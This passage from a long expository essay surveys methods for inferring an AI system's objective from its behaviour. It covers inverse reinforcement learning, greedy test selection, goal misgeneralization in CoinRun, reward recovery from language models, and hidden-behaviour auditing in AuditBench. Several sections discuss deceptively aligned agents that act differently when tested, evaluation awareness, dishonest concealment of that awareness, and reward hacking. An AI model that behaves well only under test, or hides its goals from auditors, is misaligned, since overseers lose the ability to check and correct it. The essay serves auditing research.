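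But the procedure starts from a goal that the experimenter knows the agent is pursuing. This may be close enough to true for a system that follows instructions. A system with its own goal might choose the answer that serves that goal, and the experimenter would then recover false beliefs and use them to infer a false reward. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that choices alone can determine both beliefs and utilities, but his theorem requires strict rationality and a ranking of all possible actions. Richens and colleagues note that most current systems don't meet those conditions. Their own proof covers only agents that can see the full state of their environment, a restriction that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) aims to lift.

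### Agents that change during the tests

The consistent set combines evidence from many experiments, on the assumption that the agent has the same reward function in all of them. If the agent's reward changes halfway through, the experimenter is combining facts about two agents. If state 3 is worth 0.4 at the first gamble and 0.7 soon after, the binary search gets stuck at 0.5, a value the reward never had, as it did after a single mistake. Repeating the tests at higher odds would reveal a contradiction, but wouldn't show whether the agent had changed, made a mistake or never had a goal.

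With software, the experimenter can avoid much of this by saving a copy and starting every test from it, which is impossible with a mouse. The result describes the saved copy, and a system that keeps learning in use may gradually become different from that copy.

Copying the agent still leaves a conflict between two of the theorem's assumptions. The agent must know each new environment, so unless someone tells it the probabilities, it has to learn them by trying actions. While it learns, it makes choices that are not optimal given the facts, and applying Ng and Russell's inequality would treat those choices as preferences. The experimenter has to record the policy after the learning ends and be sure that learning about the environment didn't change the agent's reward.

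### Agents that can tell they are being tested

An agent can also act differently in tests than in real use without changing, like the deceptively aligned system that wants to reach a but goes to b to avoid being retrained. Real use is one of the environments that physics allows, so in principle Harris's experimenter also sees the system go to a. If the list of states leaves out the threat of retraining, the two choices together imply that a and b have equal rewards, so the system appears to prefer neither. If the list includes the threat, both choices can fit the goal of reaching a.

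Whether a situation counts as a test here depends on what the agent believes. If testers watched real use openly enough for the agent to notice, that use would become another test. An unlimited experimenter can build a test that nobody could distinguish from real use, but actual testers can't, and they usually test an agent before release, when there is no real use to observe.

Several groups have measured how well language models can tell tests from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. In the most recent study, *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of AI systems at work, drawn from 413 tests and 333 real interactions, and asked whether each came from a test. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The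 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three companies' closed model families, the newest model scored highest.

These scores measure what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they then act differently. The real interactions came from public collections, which may not resemble what any company's users send. Some of the apparent skill may come from irrelevant clues, since every model judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use than those written by others, though Li and colleagues tried to correct for this. They also note that a model might hide its ability by answering dishonestly, which nobody has yet tested.

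Other evidence suggests that the ability to recognize tests affects behavior. Li and colleagues cite studies in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals that go with awareness of a test, and the models' behavior on safety tests changed. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is checking, or badly because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Both good and bad behavior in a recognizable test are therefore ambiguous evidence about a model's goal.

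Testers can bring tests closer to real use by taking a real conversation, deleting the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote the original conversation still affected whether it looked like a test, even after they had regenerated up to nine messages. The method also relies on past conversations, so it can't show what a model would do in a situation that no user has yet put it in.

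## What a limited set of tests has shown

Real testers have a limited choice of environments and time for only a few of them. After their theorem about the omnipotent experimenter, Amin and Singh studied an experimenter in this position, who has a fixed set of environments. This experimenter can learn no more than trying every environment in the set would reveal. If the set contains only mazes with red doors, "reach doors" and "reach red things" will both remain in the consistent set of objectives. The experimenter can control how quickly the rest of the consistent set shrinks.

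### Choosing the next environment

Amin and Singh judge an experiment by how much volume it removes from the consistent set. Their rule for choosing experiments is greedy, meaning that it looks only one experiment ahead. For each environment on the menu, the experimenter works out which policies the agent might follow, given the rewards still possible, and finds the one that would rule out the least. The experimenter then picks the environment where this worst case rules out the most. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the list of experiments so far and $f(\mathcal{E})$ is the volume they have ruled out, the next environment is

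$$\arg\max_E \; \min_{R \in K(\mathcal{E})} \; \min_{\pi \in \text{OPT}(E,R)} \; f\big(\mathcal{E} + (E,\pi)\big) - f(\mathcal{E}),$$

where $\text{OPT}(E,R)$ is the set of optimal policies for reward $R$ in environment $E$.

For example, suppose that four states, a, b, c and d, each have a reward between 0 and 1, and that each environment on the menu offers a choice between two of them. The agent has already chosen a over b and c over d, which leaves six of the 24 possible rankings, all with the same volume. Offering a against d is a poor test because a ranks above d in five of the six, so if the agent chooses a, the test rules out only a sixth of the remaining volume. Offering a against c rules out half of it whichever the agent chooses, so the greedy rule selects that test. The omnipotent experimenter's tournament includes the same comparison, between the winners of two earlier pairs.

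Volume measures only experimental unidentifiability. No test can remove rescaled and shifted versions of the real reward from the consistent set, but with three or more states they form a flat sheet, which has no volume. The volume can therefore fall to zero while this representational ambiguity remains. Volume can also overstate progress. With 100 states, narrowing each of 99 rewards to a tenth of its range shrinks the volume to $10^{-99}$ of what it was, even if the last reward could still take any value in its range.

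The greedy rule is nearly as good as the best possible strategy, even one that plans many experiments ahead. Let $\text{OPT}_n$ be the volume that the best strategy is guaranteed to rule out with $n$ experiments, and let the gap be $\text{OPT}_n$ minus the volume already ruled out. Amin and Singh prove that some environment on the menu is guaranteed to close at least $1/n$ of the gap. Otherwise, every environment would have a possible result that closed less than $1/n$ of it. Because experiments have diminishing returns, any $n$ such results together would leave part of the gap open. But the best strategy closes the whole gap with $n$ experiments, whatever the results.

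The greedy rule picks the environment with the best guarantee, so each experiment leaves at most $1 - 1/n$ of the gap. After $B$ experiments,

$$\text{OPT}_n - f(\mathcal{E}) \;\le\; \text{OPT}_n\Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)^B \;\le\; \text{OPT}_n\, e^{-B/n}.$$

The greedy rule therefore comes within $\epsilon$ of the best $n$-experiment strategy after $n \ln(\text{OPT}_n/\epsilon)$ experiments. For example, if the best strategy can guarantee ruling out 99% of the volume with 10 experiments, the greedy rule can guarantee ruling out 98% with 46.

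This proof, like the theorem about the omnipotent experimenter, assumes that the agent never makes a mistake. A greedy experimenter is especially vulnerable to mistakes by the agent, because it avoids any test whose answer seems to follow from earlier ones. If the agent chose b over a by accident, the experimenter would not ask again.

### A simulation with 25 mazes

Amin and Singh tested the rule on a simulated agent in a grid of 10 by 10 squares, where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One random square had a reward of 10, five others had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. The discount factor was 0.8. The experimenter had to find the six rewarding squares and learn their relative rewards. The error was the largest difference between the estimated and real reward of any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

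The exact greedy choice was too hard to compute, so they approximated it. In each round, the program drew 10 candidate mazes at random and estimated how much of the consistent set each would rule out, using 1,000 rewards sampled from that set. They compared this method with two ways of drawing mazes at random, one of which produced more varied mazes. They also tried single-maze inference on 100 random mazes, with ten settings of the penalty on large rewards, and kept the best result.

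| Method | Mazes used | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single maze | 1 | More than 5 |
| Random mazes (better of the two kinds) | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice | 25 | 0.27 |

An error of 0.97 is nearly as large as the reward on the five minor squares, so an experimenter with random mazes could still mistake a minor square for an empty one. An error of 0.27 is small enough to prevent this if the experimenter rounds to the nearest whole number. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, and Amin and Singh suggest that these methods had already extracted everything that typical random mazes could reveal.

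For comparison, an omnipotent experimenter with 100 states would need about 19 environments to get within 0.27 on this scale, 14 for the tournaments and 5 for the gambles. Being limited to walls seems to make surprisingly little difference. But the simulation had help that the omnipotent experimenter doesn't need. After each round, the program picked one reward from the consistent set with a version of Ng and Russell's rule, which prefers rewards that are zero in most states, and the real reward was zero in 94 of the 100. The mazes also could not reveal the reward's scale, which had to come from the assumed maximum of 10. When Amin and Singh roughly doubled the penalty on large rewards, the rule began to return the trivial reward, which is zero everywhere.

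### When someone else chooses the tests

A tester often has to learn from whatever situations come up. Amin and colleagues (2017) study a learner that acts on behalf of a person whose reward it doesn't know. Tasks can arrive in any order, even an adversarial one. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy's value is more than $\epsilon$ below the best possible, the learner has made a mistake, and the person demonstrates the right policy.

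The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, around all the rewards still possible and acts as if the one at its center were real. When it makes a mistake, the demonstrated policy is better than its own under the real reward but no better under the central one. The real reward must therefore lie on a known side of a flat cut through the center. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains.

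With $d$ unknown rewards, each cut reduces the volume at least by a factor of $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$. No cut removes a reward that is within $\epsilon/2$ of the real one in every state, so the volume can't shrink indefinitely. Comparing the starting volume with the smallest possible one limits the number of mistakes $M$:

$$M \le 2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon},$$

which is of order $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)$. For 10 unknown rewards between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 mistakes. It is the same whether the learner faces two thousand tasks or a billion.

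Amin and colleagues also prove that no learner can guarantee fewer than order $d \log(1/\epsilon)$ mistakes. In the proof, an adversary asks about one state at a time and sets the task reward so that the person's best choice is equally likely to be either option. The learner gets about half of these choices wrong. One pass through all $d$ states halves the uncertainty about each, so the adversary can make about $\log(1/\epsilon)$ passes. An experimenter who chooses the tasks needs only order $\log(1/\epsilon)$ demonstrations, so losing control of the tests increases the number needed by at least a factor of $d$.

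The limit on mistakes doesn't guarantee that the learner identifies the reward. If the same task arrives every day, the learner copies the first demonstration and makes no more mistakes, but learns nothing more. Amin and colleagues prove that if no possible task could cause another mistake, the learner's estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the real reward in every state. But the learner can't ensure this when it doesn't choose the tasks, and a long run without mistakes doesn't prove it. Similarly, someone who predicts a trained system correctly for a year has only shown that their account of its objective works for the situations that came up. The experimental ambiguity about other situations may be as large as it was on the first day.

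### Moving the coin

Jack Koch, who had doubted that any objective could hold across every environment, helped test trained agents under a small set of changes. He and his coauthors released a first version of the work in 2021 and published it in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). They present the results as the first demonstrations of agents that keep their skills in new conditions but use them for the wrong goal.

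The main experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. Going for the coin and going to the right end therefore earned the same reward in every training level.

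In the test levels, the coin was in a random place the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This rules out "get the coin" as an explanation of its behavior and leaves "go right". Langosco and colleagues connect their result to Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability, since only the test levels could distinguish the two rewards.

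An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the score alone is hard to interpret. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. With so many levels, the difference of 3.63 percentage points is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the agent wanted the coin. A trained agent avoids monsters and lava better than a crude program, so it survives to pass more coins. Individual levels were more informative. In one, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind the agent.

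Armstrong and colleagues also tested a remedy, a proprietary method called ACE. Two of the five authors, including Armstrong, worked at the company Aligned AI. ACE used 50 of the new levels, without any information about reward, to produce two candidate rewards, which corresponded to the coin and the right end. A person could then choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A single answer can therefore settle an ambiguity that 100,000 levels had left open, but only if the right reward is one of the two candidates.

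Varying the coin's position during training also reduces the failure. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to ignore it. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. These changes produce a different agent, so the results show how to avoid the problem but don't reveal the original agent's objective.

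It isn't always so easy to fix. In another experiment, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and when the cheese was moved, the agent still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner. Until the region was quite large, the agents still tended to go to the corner rather than to the cheese, even though doing so no longer earned the full reward in training.

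### Right, or up to the wall

Moving the coin ruled out only one candidate objective. "Go to the wall at the end" also fits the agent's behavior in both the training and the test levels. To separate it from "go right", Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. In all 114 runs that reached the wall, the agent passed through and kept moving right. An agent whose objective was to be at the wall would have stopped there or come back.

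The agent's internals suggested a different answer. During training, one part of the network, called the actor, chooses actions, and another, called the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. In 950 images from various stages of the levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. In the levels with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent went through the wall and then fell. A tester who treated the critic's estimate as the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. The critic doesn't choose actions after training, so the result shows that a number inside a network can look like a goal without driving behavior. For the same reason, it isn't a case of a mesa-objective that differs from the behavioral objective, and Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't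 demonstrate mesa-optimization.

In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to get there. A test like this shows which of two rewards equally consistent with training better fits the agent's behavior. It doesn't show that the agent is wrong, since nothing in training determined whether color or shape mattered.

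Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests, rewarding it only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The researchers describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. "Collect all the keys, then open the chests" would also fit much of this behavior, and choosing between the two descriptions would take more tests.

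None of these tests rules out mistaken beliefs. The CoinRun agent may be after coins but have learned that they are always at the right end, so that it doesn't recognize one anywhere else. Langosco and colleagues mention that the agent might not recognize a coin in a new place. The agent would then resemble the cleaning robot with false beliefs about dirt, and its behavior would be a failure of capability. The two accounts predict what it will do in the next level equally well. They differ on whether the agent would behave differently if it were better at recognizing coins, which one could test only by changing the agent.

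### Deciding whether there is an objective at all

Langosco and colleagues use the term "behavioral objective" for the reward that the agent appears to optimize in the new environment, but they don't define it through perfect inverse reinforcement learning. They adapt a method that Laurent Orseau, one of the coauthors, had developed with others to compare two kinds of explanation for a path $\tau$ that a system takes. One explanation is that the system is an agent, which pursues some reward $R$. The other is that it is a device $d$, which follows a fixed rule and pursues nothing. Each explanation assigns the path a probability:

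$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The weights $\eta$ are the initial probabilities of the rewards and rules. If $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average than $p_{\text{dev}}$ in the new environment, the system counts as goal-directed. If it also gets little of the reward it trained on, it has the wrong goal. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible objective.

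They tried this on paths they generated in a 20-by-20 grid to imitate four kinds of behavior. Each possible objective was to reach a particular square, with some random errors allowed. Each device chose its next move based on the type of square in front of it. The middle columns of the table give the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behavior | As an agent | As a device | Probability of an agent |
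|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Gets lost when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 7% |
| Finds the goal anywhere | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The comparison of agents and devices correctly distinguishes a system that competently goes to the wrong place from one that has lost its way, which the definition based on the omnipotent experimenter can't do. It doesn't assign a strange new objective to a lost system, and a single mistake makes the real objective less probable without ruling it out. A bottle cap would count as a device, since "hold still" explains all its behavior.

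These advantages come from choices that the 2019 definition left open. The list of rewards includes only rewards for reaching particular squares. If it also included rewards for doing whatever a given device does, the agent explanation could fit a bottle cap as well as the device explanation does. The model of errors, the initial probabilities and the set of possible devices also affect the answer. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful initial probabilities are generally hard to specify and that the calculation soon becomes infeasible in large environments. They did this calculation only for the grid. For CoinRun, they did as most people would and proposed an objective after watching the agent, then tested it against alternatives.

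### Recovering a language model's reward

For a language model, an environment can be just a prompt, and an action can be a whole reply. Researchers need to know the real reward to check an inferred one, so in several studies they train a model on a known reward and then try to recover that reward from the model's text.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Training had rewarded the models for text that a classifier rated as less toxic. The researchers paired non-toxic text from each trained model with toxic text from the same model before this training, then looked for a reward function that scored the non-toxic text higher. The reward was a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the text inside the original model. The fitting procedure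 favored a wide margin between the two scores and gave pairs ranked in the wrong order twice the weight of those ranked correctly.

In a simple trial, the smaller model completed sentences of the form "The [something] is [adjective]". The recovered reward identified text of the preferred kind with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90, meaning that 75% of what it selected was correct and that it found 90% of what it should have. Its ranking of the sentences agreed less well with the real one, with a correlation of 0.40. On real comments, the recovered rewards classified text as toxic or not with an accuracy of 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. (The abstract gives a more modest "up to 85%".)

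These rewards classified labeled comments slightly more accurately than the classifier used in training. That is useful for a toxicity filter, but it shows that the recovered reward differs from the real one, so accuracy on these comments is an imperfect test of recovery. The choice of pairs is a greater concern. If the researchers select non-toxic text from one model and toxic text from the other, a reward that separates the two will detect toxicity even if the trained model was optimizing something else.

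Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing a single one. They also trained a model to produce less toxic text and compared its replies with those of the original model. In their account, a reply $o$ has a reward $\theta^\top \phi(o)$, where $\phi(o)$ is a list of features of the text and $\theta$ is their unknown weights. If $o^+$ is the trained model's reply to a prompt and $o^-$ is the original model's, the probability that $o^+$ is the preferred one is

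$$P(o^+ \succ o^- \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,\theta^\top(\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-))}}.$$

This is the noisy choice described earlier, applied to two options. The analysis starts with a distribution over weights centered on zero, so that no feature matters more than another, and updates it in rounds as it adds more pairs.

Bou and colleagues measure progress by the logarithm of the determinant of the distribution's covariance matrix, which falls as the distribution gets narrower. This measure is the probabilistic counterpart of Amin and Singh's volume and tracks experimental unidentifiability. Representational unidentifiability doesn't shrink, because the scale of the reward still depends on the initial distribution and the value the researchers fix for $\alpha$, and an added constant cancels in the difference.

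The measure also shares volume's weakness, and a shortcut in the calculation makes it worse. To keep the computation manageable, Bou and colleagues approximate the distribution by one in which the weights are independent. Suppose that insults and exclamation marks always appear together in the data. The data then determine only the sum of their two weights, much as red-door mazes can't separate doors from redness. If each weight starts with a variance of 1 and the data add 99 units of precision about the sum, the true variance of each weight is still about 0.5, but the approximation gives 0.01. An auditor would see the distribution contract sharply and might conclude that insults and exclamation marks mattered equally, although the data would fit equally well if only insults mattered.

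Two further checks partly guard against this. In one, Bou and colleagues add irrelevant keywords to prompts, which should make the model of the reward less certain. If it becomes more confident, it has probably learned a shortcut. In the other, they train the original model again with the recovered reward and compare the result with training on the real one. They report similar training behavior and similar reductions in toxicity, and they also applied the method to a reward for helpfulness. The second check shows that the recovered reward can stand in for the real one on the prompts tested, but it can't distinguish between two rewards that favor the same replies to those prompts. It would therefore pass a reward for avoiding exclamation marks if insults still came with exclamation marks.

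*IR$^3$* (2026) also compares a model before and after training, with the aim of detecting and reducing reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its trainers didn't intend. It assumes that training changed the original policy $\pi_0$ into the new policy $\pi_E$ by making each reply $\tau$ to a prompt $x$ more likely in proportion to $e^{R(x,\tau)}$. Rearranging gives

$$R(x,\tau) = \log \frac{\pi_E(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_0(\tau \mid x)} + \log Z(x),$$

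where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To avoid calculating $Z(x)$, the method mixes one reply from the trained model with several from the original and fits a reward that picks out the trained model's reply. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for all replies to a prompt, it cancels. The behavior therefore says nothing about how rewarding one prompt is compared with another. This is potential shaping in its simplest form: with only one reply and no later state, all that remains of the shaping term is a number that depends on the prompt.

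All three methods explain the difference between two models, so they recover what training added. A preference that the original model already had, and that training left alone, cancels out. The methods are therefore suitable for checking a round of training, but the reward they recover is not the behavioral objective of the whole system.

Scoring a recovered reward by its agreement with the training reward also assumes that training worked. A good method applied to the CoinRun agent should return "go right", but this would be scored as wrong because the training reward was for reaching the coin. Agreement with the training reward is convincing evidence of correct recovery only if there is some other reason to believe that the model learned that reward. This seems likely enough for a small model trained to avoid toxic words, but auditors worry about models that might have learned something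 else, and for those there is no known correct answer to score against.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

The logistic formula also applies to choices between outcomes. A tester can ask a language model many times which of two outcomes it prefers and look for utilities that reproduce the frequencies. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the model picks A over B 73% of the time, the utility of A is about 1 higher than that of B. If it also picks B over C 73% of the time, the utilities predict that it will pick A over C 88% of the time. The tester can check such predictions on pairs left out of the fit.

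The check fails if the model usually picks C over A, because no set of utilities then fits its choices, as with the agent with the three-way cycle. If the check succeeds, the tester has reduced the experimental ambiguity about the outcomes on the list, though the units still come from the formula. The outcomes must also mean the same thing to the model each time, whatever the wording and order of the question. Since the evidence consists of answers, it doesn't show whether the model would act on these preferences during a task. To find out, the tester would have to place the model in situations where its actions brought about one outcome or the other.

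### Searching for a planted behavior

An auditor may not know what kind of objective to look for. To practice on such cases, researchers can train a model to behave in an unusual way and see whether someone who hasn't been told about the behavior can find it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models for this purpose, covering 14 hidden behaviors, two techniques for instilling them and two levels of adversarial training. One concern was that models trained this way sometimes readily reveal their hidden behavior, which a capable model trying to hide something presumably wouldn't do.

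*AuditBench* automates the search for a hidden behavior. An AI agent talks to the model over several turns, uses a set of tools, and then guesses what the behavior is. The researchers planted the behavior, so they can check the guess. They varied the tools, from ways of prompting the model to methods for examining its internal workings. The agent succeeded most often with tools that used only the model's inputs and outputs, together with software that helped it organize the search.

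An auditing agent searching this way is much like Amin and Singh's restricted experimenter. It sees the results of earlier prompts before choosing the next, and a good prompt separates explanations that have fitted every result so far. But nobody has a list of all possible hidden behaviors, so the agent can't calculate how much of the set of remaining explanations a prompt would rule out, and the guarantee for greedy selection doesn't apply. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

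The success of behavioral tools on these models is encouraging for efforts to learn a system's objective from outside. It may not carry over to objectives that arise by accident in training, which nobody designed to be describable in a sentence. Finding a hidden behavior also doesn't establish that the behavior serves a goal. A model that keeps recommending one company's products may be trying to increase that company's sales, or it may just have a habit of mentioning them. An auditor could separate these explanations by telling the model that recommendations now reduce the company's sales, much as the reversed environment tested whether a bottle cap has the objective of keeping water in the bottle.
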